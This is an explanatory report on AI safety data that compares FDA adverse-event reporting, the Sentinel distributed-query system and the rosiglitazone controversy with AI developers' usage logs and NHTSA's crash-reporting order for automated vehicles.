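# Who holds the safety data: AI developers' usage records and drug regulators' adverse-event databases

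## How drug regulators learn of harms and act on them, and where AI differs

Manufacturers, doctors and patients report suspected harms from medicines already on sale to a database run by a public regulator. The regulator can then order a new warning or, with more difficulty, take the drug off the market. In AI, by contrast, the company that sells a chatbot or an automated car holds the fullest record of how the product behaves in use. The company has a commercial interest in what that record shows, and public authorities see mainly what it chooses to send them or what the law requires it to send.

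Usage data are the records a developer keeps of how people use its system. They consist of conversations or sensor logs, the metadata attached to them (time, account, software version), safety flags, and statistics the developer draws from these records. The developer has these data only if the system runs on its servers or reports back to them. It gets none when someone downloads a model and runs it on a private machine.

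Most of the other terms come from drug safety. An adverse event is a harm that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. At the time of a report, nobody may be able to tell whether a patient's kidneys failed because of the new antibiotic or because of the infection. A signal is a pattern in safety data that suggests a new or more frequent harm and calls for investigation. A denominator is the amount of use (patients treated, miles driven, conversations held), and dividing a count of harms by it gives a rate. A regulator that knows only that forty patients died cannot tell whether that was forty out of four thousand or forty out of four million.

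### What reaches the regulator

Approval leaves some questions about a drug's safety open. The trials before approval enrol relatively few patients for a short time, and doctors then prescribe the drug to a much wider range of people, many of whom have other illnesses and take other medicines. Swank, in *FDA's Postmarketing Drug Safety Surveillance System*, cites a study of 222 new treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 32 per cent later had a safety problem serious enough to lead to a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US label), a public safety notice or a withdrawal.

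FDA's main instrument for finding such problems has been the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, or FAERS, a database of individual reports that go back to 1969. FDA's *Postmarketing Adverse Event Reporting Compliance Program* requires reports from every company with an approved application and from the manufacturers, packers and distributors named on a label. A valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug and an event. It doesn't have to show that the drug caused the event, which may be an overdose, a withdrawal symptom or the drug's failure to work. Reporting is voluntary for doctors, pharmacists and patients. According to FDA, they may report to the agency or to the manufacturer, which must then pass the report on to the agency.

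A manufacturer's deadline for reporting an adverse event to FDA depends on whether the event is serious and unexpected. An event is serious if it results in death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if a doctor judges that the patient may need treatment to prevent one of these. It is unexpected if the drug's label does not already describe it. The manufacturer must report an event that is both serious and unexpected within 15 days of learning of it, according to U.S. Pharmacist's *Reporting Adverse Drug Events*. FDA requires other reports every quarter for the first three years after approval and every year after that. Because the 15 days start when the company receives the report, a patient who waits six months to mention a side effect delays FDA's learning of it by six months, even if everyone follows the rules.

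FDA owns FAERS, but about 95 per cent of the reports in it come through manufacturers and about 5 per cent come directly from patients and health professionals, according to Swank's figures, which run to the end of 2019. Swank says reporting depends partly on the quality of a manufacturer's own surveillance, as well as on press coverage and class actions. FDA investigators inspect companies' adverse-event records to check whether the companies have reported what they should. A company that does not report properly can ultimately lose its approval, as Daniel Troy, a former chief counsel of the agency, pointed out in a National Academies publication.

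A few good reports can be enough to change a drug's label. Swank cites ticagrelor, a drug that prevents clotting after a heart attack. A medical journal had described a patient on the drug who developed complete atrioventricular block, a failure of the electrical connection between the upper and lower chambers of the heart. FDA reviewers searched FAERS for cases that began within a month of the first dose. They kept those in which the block cleared up when the patient stopped the drug, or in which the patient carried on with a pacemaker. They found 26, and one more in the literature. In 15 of the patients, the block had begun within 24 hours of the first dose, and the label gained a warning. The timing makes these cases persuasive. A harm that takes years to develop, or that the patient's original illness could equally well have caused, is much harder to detect from individual reports.

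Even for ticagrelor, though, FAERS doesn't show what total the 26 should be measured against, because it holds reports of harm but no count of the people who took the drug without harm. FDA's disclaimer for the data, quoted in European Pharmaceutical Review, mentions a "lack of information about frequency of use". Manufacturers have some of this information, and their periodic reports to FDA include figures for patient exposure. But comparing the drug's risk with that of another treatment requires a record of who took the drug and what happened to them, which a company's total for exposure doesn't provide.

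The count of harms is unreliable as well. *Gap in Safety Detection* (Pkhakadze, 2026) puts the share of serious reactions that voluntary systems capture at 5 to 10 per cent. This is a rough figure from a short news brief, and the true share surely varies a good deal between drugs. Taken at face value, it would mean that 100 reports represent 1,000 to 2,000 reactions. If the share stayed constant, a regulator could calculate the total from the number of reports, but a lawsuit or a newspaper story can increase reports even when the drug's effects have not changed. A rise in reports is therefore seldom more than a reason to investigate.

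FDA is absorbing FAERS into the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform, launched on 11 March 2026, for reports on all the products it regulates, from vaccines to tobacco. Until then, FDA had handled about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, at a cost of about $37 million a year. The new system publishes reports as they come in. FDA had released FAERS data quarterly until 2025, when it switched to daily publication. The agency planned to bring in the last product groups by the end of May 2026, but in July its page on the system still described the work as under way. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that the requirements for submitting reports have not changed. A better search page also will not supply the missing denominator. The public dashboard for FAERS left out the narratives in which reporters describe what happened to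 the patient, and anyone who wanted an individual case report had to file a freedom-of-information request and accept a redacted copy.

### Sentinel and the distributed query

The denominator, the number of people who took a drug, comes from a different source. In the *Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007*, Congress told FDA to set up an active system for identifying risks without waiting for someone to report them. FDA built Sentinel, which it declared fully operational in 2016.

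FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* describes how Sentinel works. Insurers and other health care organisations, which FDA calls Data Partners, keep their billing and medical records behind their own firewalls and convert them into a common format. When FDA has a question, it designs a study with a coordinating body, the Sentinel Operations Center, which writes one program and sends it to the partners. In this process, called a distributed query, each partner runs the program on its own system and returns only totals, without patient identifiers. The centre combines these into a report for FDA. FDA has no direct access to the partners' records and keeps no copy of them.

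The Sentinel network included 138.7 million people whose records were still growing, according to figures the Sentinel Initiative updated in October 2025. Its *What's Happening with Sentinel* still gave that number in September 2026. The database also contains 541.5 million patient identifiers from the years since 2000, but a person who changes health plans may get a new identifier, so this is not a count of people. Sentinel can also lose track of patients partway through when they change plans, which makes slow harms harder to study.

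In July 2023, the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in patients taking GLP-1 receptor agonists, the class of diabetes and obesity medicines that includes semaglutide (Wegovy). The reports alone could not show whether the drugs were responsible, because some of the many people taking them would have become suicidal anyway.

So FDA queried Sentinel, and ten data partners ran the query on records from October 2015 to September 2023. It compared 1,161,983 people with type 2 diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug with 1,081,155 who had started an SGLT-2 inhibitor, another type of diabetes drug. The Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* reports 1.13 cases of intentional self-harm per 1,000 person-years on the GLP-1 drugs and 1.22 on the SGLT-2 inhibitors, after adjustment for differences between the groups. (A thousand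 person-years is a thousand people followed for a year, or five hundred for two.) The hazard ratio, which compares the risk in the two groups over time, was 0.93, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.08. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The result is evidence against a large increase in risk, but it does not rule out a small one. A comparison with DPP-4 inhibitors, a third class of diabetes drugs, gave almost the same ratio, 0.94.

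On 13 January 2026 FDA asked the makers of Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound to remove the warning about suicidal behaviour from their labels. Besides Sentinel, FDA relied on a review of published studies and a pooled analysis of 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients, which also found no increase (FDA, 2026). It had good reason to want more than one kind of evidence, because the main Sentinel comparison covered people with diabetes, whereas the three labels were for weight loss, and because insurance claims can show treated injuries but are a poor guide to what a patient was thinking.

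Other queries have led to new warnings. After a single published case described an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously on nadolol, a beta-blocker, FDA used Sentinel to find out how often children received such drugs and how often this happened to them. The findings, with evidence from other sources, led to a label change for beta-blockers. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) lists four label changes and one product withdrawal among the results of three years' work. It also lists 17 studies after which FDA decided, partly because of Sentinel's findings, to take no action. The report notes that claims data often lack the clinical detail a study needs, so FDA has begun to add electronic health records.

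A regulator can use data without owning them, but it needs the right to set the question, records stored in a form that one program can read, and data holders it can trust to run the program properly. The last condition attracts little attention in Sentinel because insurers and hospitals do not make the drug under investigation. The Sentinel Operations Center also provides some protection against error by publishing the results of these analyses and, for the comparative ones, the code, so that other researchers can repeat the work on their own data.

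### Getting a warning onto the label

Before 2007, FDA could ask a company to add a known risk to a drug's label but could not require it. FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2013) states that companies usually negotiated over the wording, that the talks were often long, and that the agency had few ways to end them. It could warn the public itself, treat the drug as misbranded if it judged that the missing warning made it so, or start proceedings to withdraw approval. Withdrawal would take the drug away from the patients it was helping. The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) observed that for a drug with unique benefits this threat could "ring hollow", as companies presumably knew.

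Congress gave FDA new powers in September 2007, a few months after an outside analysis raised alarm about the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. FDA could now require companies to carry out studies and trials after approval, to change a label for safety reasons, and to follow a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, which is a plan for controlling a known danger (Racoosin, 2025). In May 2008, FDA used the last of these powers to require a patient guide and a communication plan for the smoking-cessation drug Chantix.

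FDA's power over drug labels comes from section 505(o)(4) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA can use it when it has "new safety information", which means information about a serious risk that it has become aware of since it approved the drug. The information may come from a trial, an adverse event report, a later study, the scientific literature, Sentinel or other scientific data that FDA thinks appropriate. A new analysis of old data is enough, so a company cannot object that FDA has had the figures in its files for years. FDA then writes to the company, naming the source and the risk and proposing a label change. The statute sets a deadline for nearly every step after that letter.

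| Step | Who acts | Deadline in section 505(o)(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the new safety information | FDA | Promptly, with no fixed number of days |
| Reply, with proposed wording or reasons for refusing | Company | 30 days from the notice |
| Discussion, if FDA disagrees with the reply | Both | No more than 30 days from the reply, unless FDA extends it |
| Order to change the label | FDA | Within 15 days of the end of the discussion |
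| Submission of the ordered change | Company | 15 days from the order, or an appeal within 5 days |

If nobody extends or appeals, the last date in this sequence falls 90 days after the notice, and FDA may shorten the timetable if public health requires it. A company that neither complies nor appeals is breaking the law. FDA's power to order label changes covers only prescription drugs and biological products (medicines made from living material, such as vaccines and antibodies), and its 2013 guidance excludes over-the-counter drugs. FDA still often requests changes, as it did with the GLP-1 labels in 2026, but it can now issue an order if a company refuses, which it could not do in 2006.

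Companies also used to promise studies after approval and then fail to start them. The Institute of Medicine reported that 797 such commitments, 65 per cent of the total, had not been started in 2005. Section 505(o)(3) now lets FDA require these studies, but FDA must first find that adverse event reports and Sentinel will not answer the question. Before it orders a clinical trial, it must find that a study would not be sufficient. Where Sentinel is sufficient, FDA does the work itself. According to the Sentinel Operations Center, it had taken on 26 serious risks of 11 drugs in this way by the end of 2024. One was the risk of serious infection in patients with Crohn's disease on ustekinumab, which suppresses the immune system. FDA ran the study, concluded that the existing label was adequate, and did not change it. Whether or not Congress intended it, the rule means that a manufacturer does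 not get to design and conduct the inquiry into its own product when public means are sufficient.

Withdrawing approval is much slower. The company is entitled to notice and a hearing unless the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds an imminent hazard to the public, a standard that is hard to meet. The Institute of Medicine found that nearly all withdrawals have been voluntary.

Withdrawing a drug can take years if the company refuses to cooperate, as happened with Makena, an injection to reduce the risk of premature birth. FDA approved it in 2011 under its accelerated procedure, which allows a drug onto the market on provisional evidence if the company undertakes a further trial. That trial reported in 2019 and found no benefit. FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval in October 2020, but the company contested the proposal. The hearing took place in October 2022 and the final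 decision came in April 2023, four years after the trial's result and two and a half after the proposal. Doctors could prescribe the drug throughout. The dispute was about whether Makena worked rather than about a newly discovered danger, and a deadly drug would no doubt have been withdrawn faster. Still, the process took this long even though the law already provided for expedited withdrawal. Congress revised the procedure for accelerated approvals in December 2022, too late to affect Makena.

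### What an AI developer has, and what it lacks

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers handles every exchange, whereas a drug company does not see patients take its tablets. The chatbot company can record what the user typed, what the system replied, when this happened, which version of the model was running and whether a safety filter reacted. It can count the conversations of a worrying kind and divide by the total number of conversations, a calculation that FAERS does not allow. FDA had to infer ticagrelor's role from timing and from what happened when patients stopped taking it, but a chatbot company can read the logged reply that may have done the harm.

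AI developers' usage records have gaps. Developers delete many conversations after a fixed period because of their own privacy promises or the law. Contracts with business customers may forbid the developer from keeping or reading the data. When another firm builds an app on the model, the developer may receive the text of a request without knowing who the user is or whether the user is a child. A regulator that wanted a full count would have to ask several companies, much as the FDA has to ask several insurers, and there is currently no common format for their replies.

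The larger gap in developers' records is what happens to users after a conversation. Sentinel can connect a prescription to an emergency room visit months later because the same insurer pays for both. A chat log stops when the user closes the window. If someone describes a plan for suicide and never logs in again, the developer cannot tell from its records whether that person died, found help or switched to a competitor. The developer's records show the amount of use, which FAERS lacks, but they contain few of the harms that FAERS collects, and mostly just conversations that look as though harm might follow. A vehicle company has more to go on because a car's sensors record a crash, although they do not record the later course of an injury.

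A link to medical records would not settle the question of cause either. Swank warns that an adverse event may be a symptom of the disease for which the patient was taking the drug. The same problem is acute with chatbots, because despair may be the reason someone turns to one. A high rate of suicide among heavy users would call for investigation, but it would not by itself show that the chatbot had made anyone worse. Finding that out would require a comparison group, as in the GLP-1 study, and it is not obvious whether that should be people who told a friend, people who used a different chatbot, or some other group.

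If an authority sent a Sentinel-style program to an AI developer, the developer would run it on the records of its own product, with its own revenue at stake. No insurer in Sentinel is in that position. The method could still be useful, since drug manufacturers also report on their own products. But FDA relies heavily on inspecting those manufacturers and on its power to punish them for failing to report, and AI law provides much less of either. California, New York and the European Union have introduced duties to report certain incidents, but a company needs no general approval to sell a chatbot in the United States, so there is no approval to withdraw.

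The FDA uses Sentinel records that it does not hold, and before 2007 it knew of risks that it had no power to add to a drug's label. Holding data, seeing them and being able to act on them are therefore separate things. For a drug, a car or a chatbot, it helps to ask separately who holds the data, who can see them, who must report and who can act.

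## Rosiglitazone: a drug risk found in data the manufacturer had been made to publish

Rosiglitazone is a tablet that lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. Its manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), sold it as Avandia. It came onto the US market in 1999, and by 2006 sales had reached nearly $3.4 billion a year. The worry was that it might cause heart attacks. Reports to FAERS could show little about that, because more than 65 per cent of deaths among people with diabetes have cardiovascular causes anyway. The evidence had to come from trials comparing people who took rosiglitazone with people who didn't. GSK had run most of those trials, and the results of many had never appeared in a journal.

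### A settlement about an antidepressant

On 2 June 2004, New York attorney general Eliot Spitzer sued GSK over a different drug, the antidepressant Paxil. According to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*, the suit alleged that GSK had withheld trials in which Paxil worked no better than a placebo in children and adolescents and in some cases was more likely to cause suicidal thoughts. The suit cited a 1998 internal memo about managing the release of the data to "minimize any potential negative commercial impact". A GSK spokeswoman told CBS News that the company had already released the data in other ways, including posters and letters to health professionals, and was settling to avoid the cost of litigation.

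GSK had announced a public register of trial results on 18 June, sixteen days after the suit, so it is debatable how far the settlement forced it to publish. Medical Xpress (2010) treats the posting as a consequence of the settlement. The consent order of 26 August certainly made publication an obligation. The Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure, Will Post Past Study Results* reports that GSK had until the end of 2005 to post summaries of all trials completed since 27 December 2000, and of older ones if they were likely to matter to a doctor's judgement. GSK also paid $2.5 million. *New standard of disclosure set* (Kondro, 2004) reports that the obligation ran for ten years and covered the type and severity of side effects, changes of method partway through a trial, and early terminations.

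The first results went online on 1 September 2004. They came from 65 trials of Avandia, which was not part of the lawsuit, and thirty employees had spent a month assembling them.

### From 116 trials to an odds ratio

Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, found GSK's register in late April 2007, when it had been open for more than two and a half years. His *Oral Testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* describes the search that led him to it. In September 2006 a trial called DREAM, which tested whether rosiglitazone could prevent diabetes, reported 15 heart attacks on the drug and 9 on placebo. In December another trial, ADOPT, reported a heart attack rate 33 per cent higher on rosiglitazone than on two older drugs. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor was the 40 per cent excess he got by combining the two trials. He found five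 more trials on FDA's website, but these were still too few. Within days of finding the register, he had a paper ready to submit.

Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, screened 116 trials and kept the 48 that had assigned patients at random, lasted more than 24 weeks and treated all groups for a similar time. Six of these had recorded no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths and so could not contribute to the calculation. Of the remaining 42, 35 came from GSK's register and five from the FDA's website. Twenty-six of the trials from the register and one from the website had never appeared in a journal, so a search of journals alone would have missed 27 of the 42.

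The trials recorded 86 heart attacks and 39 cardiovascular deaths among about 15,600 patients on rosiglitazone, and 72 heart attacks and 22 cardiovascular deaths among about 12,300 patients in the comparison groups. Nissen and Wolski compared the groups using an odds ratio, which is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in the other. The odds of a heart attack are the number of people who have one divided by the number who don't. The odds ratio for heart attacks was 1.43, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.98, or from almost no increase to almost a doubling. When an event is rare, odds and risks are nearly the same, so if 10 people in 1,000 would have had a heart attack without the drug, about 14 would have had one with it. For cardiovascular death the ratio was 1.64, with an interval from 0.98 to 2.74, which just includes no difference.

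Pooling the raw totals from all the trials gives the opposite result, with heart attacks in 0.55 per cent of the rosiglitazone patients and 0.59 per cent of the others. This is because ADOPT followed patients for about four years, long enough for heart attacks to accumulate, and had twice as many patients on other drugs as on rosiglitazone. Most of the smaller trials were much shorter, and together they had more patients on rosiglitazone. The comparison group looks worse in the totals merely because a larger share of its patients were in the long trial.

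The Peto method, which Nissen and Wolski used, avoids this by comparing patients only within the same trial. For each trial, it calculates how many heart attacks the rosiglitazone group would have had if the drug made no difference. DREAM had 24 heart attacks and split its patients evenly, so the expected number was 12, and the actual 15 was an excess of 3. The method adds up these excesses over all the trials and divides the total by the sum of their variances, which measure how much each excess could vary by chance. The result is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. For DREAM alone, the variance was about 6, so the logarithm is 3 divided by 6, or 0.5, and the odds ratio is about 1.65.

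Nissen told Congress that the p-value of 0.03 for heart attacks meant a 97 per cent probability that the result was not due to chance alone. This is a common misreading. A p-value of 0.03 means that if the drug had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about three times in a hundred. It does not account for flaws in the trials.

The analysis had flaws that Nissen and Wolski could not fix from the published summaries. The summaries did not give the dates of events, so the two could not calculate how risk developed over time. They also did not show whether patients who had heart attacks were among those who died. Nissen had asked GSK for data on individual patients. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010), GSK would supply them only if a GSK statistician did the analysis, and Nissen refused. The register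 therefore gave outsiders only part of what independent access requires, because they could choose the question and publish the answer but could not check the underlying patient records.

### What GSK and FDA already had

A hint of the risk appeared before the drug went on sale. *Rosiglitazone: a case of regulatory hubris* reports that the approval trials showed more ischaemic events (in which the heart gets too little blood) on rosiglitazone, with a hazard ratio of 1.8 and an interval from 0.9 to 3.6. The FDA approved the drug based on its effect on blood sugar. European regulators asked for a long trial of its effects on the heart, and this became the RECORD trial.

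GSK had already done much the same analysis as Nissen and Wolski. By the autumn of 2005 it had pooled its own trials and found a statistically significant 29 per cent increase in ischaemic events, according to the Senate Finance Committee. An update in the summer of 2006 put the increase at 31 per cent. FDA received that update in August 2006, nine months before Nissen and Wolski's paper appeared, as its commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, told Congress in June 2007. The update came with a second GSK study, based on insurance claims, which had found no increase.

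| Analysis | Patients | Outcome | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSK's pooled trials, 2006 | 14,237 | Ischaemic events | 1.31 (1.01–1.70) |
| GSK's insurance claims study, 2006 | 33,363 | Hospital admission for heart attack or a procedure to reopen or bypass heart arteries | 0.93 (0.80–1.10) |
| Nissen and Wolski, 2007 | About 27,800 | Heart attack | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) |

FDA did not discuss either study in public. Its scientists had found a serious fault in GSK's pooled analysis, which mixed patients from different trials instead of comparing them trial by trial, and had started their own meta-analysis. Von Eschenbach defended the silence by arguing that the evidence was inconsistent and that frightened patients who stopped their tablets could lose control of their blood sugar. This is a reasonable argument, though it would be easier to accept if FDA had finished its own analysis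 sooner. In June 2007 that analysis was still a few weeks from completion.

FDA had already taken some steps on rosiglitazone's heart risks. In April 2006 it updated the label with data on heart attacks and chest pain from a trial in patients who already had heart failure. In April 2007 senior staff recommended a boxed warning about heart failure, not heart attacks. According to von Eschenbach, FDA was also already planning a public meeting of its advisers. It issued a safety alert about heart attacks on 21 May 2007, the day the *New England Journal of Medicine* published Nissen and Wolski's paper online. Von Eschenbach said FDA had not known of the paper's findings before then.

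FDA therefore held most or all of the important data, in more detail than the outsiders ever saw. It could not yet order a company to change a label, but that wasn't the obstacle here, because it had not decided what change it wanted. Through the outside paper, doctors and patients learned in May 2007 of a possible risk that the company had measured in 2005 and FDA had been studying since August 2006.

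### How later evidence weakened the signal

Two months after the paper, FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of ischaemic events, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this class of drugs. But they voted 22 to 1 to keep it on the market. At the same meeting, FDA scientists estimated that the drug had been associated with about 83,000 excess heart attacks since 1999. The accuracy of that figure depends on the risk estimate used to calculate it.

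That estimate rested on 158 heart attacks in 42 trials, none of which was designed to study the heart. Nissen and Wolski conceded that reclassifying a few events could change the result. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, pointed out that meta-analyses with so few events depend heavily on the statistical method. According to *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant with other, arguably better, corrections, although the various meta-analyses all tended towards a higher risk. The definition of the outcome mattered too. For ischaemic events as a whole, von Eschenbach gave ADOPT's hazard ratios as 0.96 against one of the older drugs and 1.16 against the other, which look much less alarming than Nissen's 33 per cent for heart attacks.

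Part of the apparent excess of heart attacks on rosiglitazone could be due to more patients leaving the comparison groups early, because a trial has less time to record a heart attack in someone who drops out. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a larger set of 54 rosiglitazone trials that went before the FDA in 2010. In 66 per cent of them, a higher proportion of patients dropped out of the comparison group than out of the rosiglitazone group.

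The RECORD trial, which GSK ran in about 4,400 patients, was supposed to settle the matter. Patients added either rosiglitazone or another standard drug to the one they were already taking. After an average of five and a half years, the two groups did not differ significantly in hospital admissions or deaths from cardiovascular causes. GSK called the trial the most reliable evidence on the drug's cardiovascular safety in *GlaxoSmithKline responds to US Senate Committee on Finance report on Avandia*. The trial did find more heart failure with rosiglitazone, and its data on heart attacks were inconclusive, according to *Pharmacological Utility of PPAR Modulation for Angiogenesis in Cardiovascular Disease*.

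Nissen (2010), in *Setting the RECORD Straight*, criticised the trial because patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug. The heart attack rate, about 0.5 per cent a year, was also less than a third of that in a similar trial of pioglitazone, rosiglitazone's main competitor, which suggested to him that RECORD had missed most of the heart attacks. By the end, 40 per cent of the rosiglitazone patients had stopped taking it. People who are not taking a drug cannot be harmed by it, so the more patients stop, the closer the ratio moves to 1, even if the drug is harmful.

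In September 2010 FDA restricted new prescriptions to patients whose blood sugar other drugs could not control, and European regulators suspended sales. FDA also halted TIDE, a trial that would have compared rosiglitazone directly with pioglitazone. It then asked for a new review of RECORD. The Duke Clinical Research Institute re-examined the trial's records and reassessed the events independently of GSK, and confirmed the original findings, as *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports. In November 2013 FDA announced it would lift most restrictions, and in December 2015 it ended the rest.

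The re-adjudication addressed the charge that people with a stake in the result had misjudged the events, but it could not correct for patients who had stopped taking the drug. The link with heart failure has held up. Any increase in heart attacks is probably smaller than 43 per cent and may be zero, and trials are unlikely to settle the question now that TIDE has been abandoned. Nissen and Wolski had asked for further investigation, so the later results do not make their paper a mistake. But FDA limited a drug for three years on evidence that it later judged insufficient, and advocates of outside access to safety data should count that as a drawback.

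### Commercial interest and the missing reports

Senate investigators obtained internal GSK emails that let readers compare the company's private conclusions with its public statements. On 3 May 2007 a peer reviewer who also consulted for GSK faxed the company the confidential manuscript of Nissen and Wolski's paper. By the next day a GSK statistician had re-analysed the trials using a different method and found "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings as presented". On 8 May the head of research, Moncef Slaoui, wrote to colleagues that the FDA, Nissen and GSK had all reached comparable conclusions about ischaemic events. On 21 May GSK announced that it strongly disagreed with the paper, which it said relied on incomplete evidence and a method with significant limitations.

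GSK did have other evidence, and Slaoui (2007), in *Statement of Moncef Slaoui*, told Congress that he believed the drug's overall safety was comparable to that of its rivals. GSK could accept the paper's calculation and still doubt that it covered all the relevant evidence, but the press release gave no indication of how closely the company's own numbers agreed with the paper's. GSK also responded by publishing interim results from RECORD. The emails indicate that its executives had decided to do this before they consulted the outside academics who were supposed to oversee the trial.

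GSK rejected the Senate report's allegations, denied concealing safety information, and said it had continuously exchanged data with FDA. The record supports GSK on one important point: it did send FDA its unfavourable analysis in 2006. The company's commercial interest is more evident in the terms on which it would share data and in how it presented the results than in its calculations.

Financial interest may also have affected opinion outside the company. *Association between industry affiliation and position on cardiovascular risk with rosiglitazone* (2010) examined articles commenting on the controversy and found that authors who took a favourable view of the drug's heart risk more often had financial ties to its manufacturer. This doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may prefer to hire doctors who already like their products. Nissen also declared research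 funding from several companies, including Takeda, which made pioglitazone, and said that he had his consulting fees paid to charity.

In 2012, GSK agreed to plead guilty to failing to report safety data on Avandia to the FDA. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*, between 2001 and 2007 GSK left certain data out of reports meant to let the FDA judge whether a drug is still safe. The omissions included data from some post-approval studies and from two studies that GSK had undertaken because European regulators were concerned about the drug's effects on the heart. The fine for this count was $242.6 million. GSK also paid $657 million to settle civil claims that it had misrepresented Avandia's safety, with no finding of liability.

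GSK pleaded guilty to withholding data it had a duty to report, but the plea did not establish that the data would have revealed a risk of heart attacks. FDA could not easily tell an incomplete report from a complete one, and the penalty came five years after the last omission. Even with heavy fines behind it, the reporting duty left FDA dependent on the company's choice of what to include. FDA did have corrective powers that GSK and the outside researchers lacked. It used them to put warnings on the label, restrict the drug, and lift the restrictions when the evidence changed.

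The register was useful because the consent order fixed its contents before anyone knew which drug the results would count against. It covered every trial since the end of 2000, favourable or not, and gave the number of patients in each group. An AI developer that volunteers a figure from its usage data chooses which figure to release, how to define it and when to release it. The nearest equivalent to GSK's register would be a fixed set of counts and denominators for every model and every period. Outsiders would then be in roughly the same position as Nissen and Wolski in 2007, able to combine the totals but not to check them against the underlying records.

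## Automated vehicles: compulsory crash reports and the Cruise video

In the United States, companies that develop automated vehicles already have to give the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counts of crashes that meet a fixed definition, but not the denominators needed to calculate crash rates. NHTSA introduced this requirement in its Standing General Order of June 2021. It needed no new law, because the vehicle safety statute lets it order any person to file reports. Farag, in *NHTSA orders crash reporting for vehicles equipped with ADAS*, quotes the agency's acting head, Steven Cliff, who expected the data to help it identify safety problems quickly. NHTSA can also order a recall if it finds a safety defect.

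### What companies must report

The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least under certain conditions, as in Waymo's robotaxis. A Level 2 driver-assistance system can steer, brake and accelerate, but the human driver must keep watching the road, as with Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current rules, which bind only the companies NHTSA has named and served with the order (106 in May 2026). A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company must still report if the system handed control back to the driver just before impact.

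| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, if it exceeds $1,000 or if the automated vehicle hit something or crashed alone | 15th of the next month | No report |
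| A near miss | No report | No report |

The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, such as the vehicle's data, a customer's complaint or a newspaper. The company must report without waiting to verify the facts. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can bring a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Because companies report only the crashes they learn about, a manufacturer whose cars send back a lot of data will probably report more crashes than one whose cars send back little, even if their systems are equally safe.

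NHTSA publishes the reports every month without personal information. A company can also ask it to withhold three items from the public as confidential business information, though NHTSA still sees them: the name of the automation version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. The public may learn that somebody died but not what the system did. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson identified three more fatal crashes in the filings in which one of Tesla's two systems was reportedly on (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). Readers might be able to tell which system it was from the version name, but a company may ask NHTSA to withhold that name.

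Compulsory reports can also contain basic errors. NHTSA says on its public data page that companies have reported driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, and that it is working with them to correct the records.

The current version took effect on 16 June 2025. It gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes, including some they previously had to report within one day. It introduced the $1,000 threshold, cut several items from the form, and stopped requiring two companies to report the same crash unless they had different information. The law firm Sidley wrote in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the order's basic structure was intact and some of its obligations were much lighter, despite speculation that the new administration would repeal it altogether.

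Under one of the smaller changes, companies no longer file a monthly report when they have no crashes to declare. This matters more than it seems to, because a company that wrongly filed an empty report had made a false statement, whereas a company that files nothing may have had no crashes, may not have heard of one, or may be hiding one.

In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. According to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA had received fourteen comments, most of them supportive, and rejected requests to add mileage, near misses and independent verification of the reports. It expected 3,704 new reports a year on driver assistance and 5,425 on automated driving. The order runs for three years from April 2025, but NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*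 calls mandatory reporting essential to the agency's work.

NHTSA says that crash reports on driver assistance have informed numerous investigations. In September 2026 it opened another, into comma.ai, one of the companies named in the order. The investigation followed five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured eleven (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

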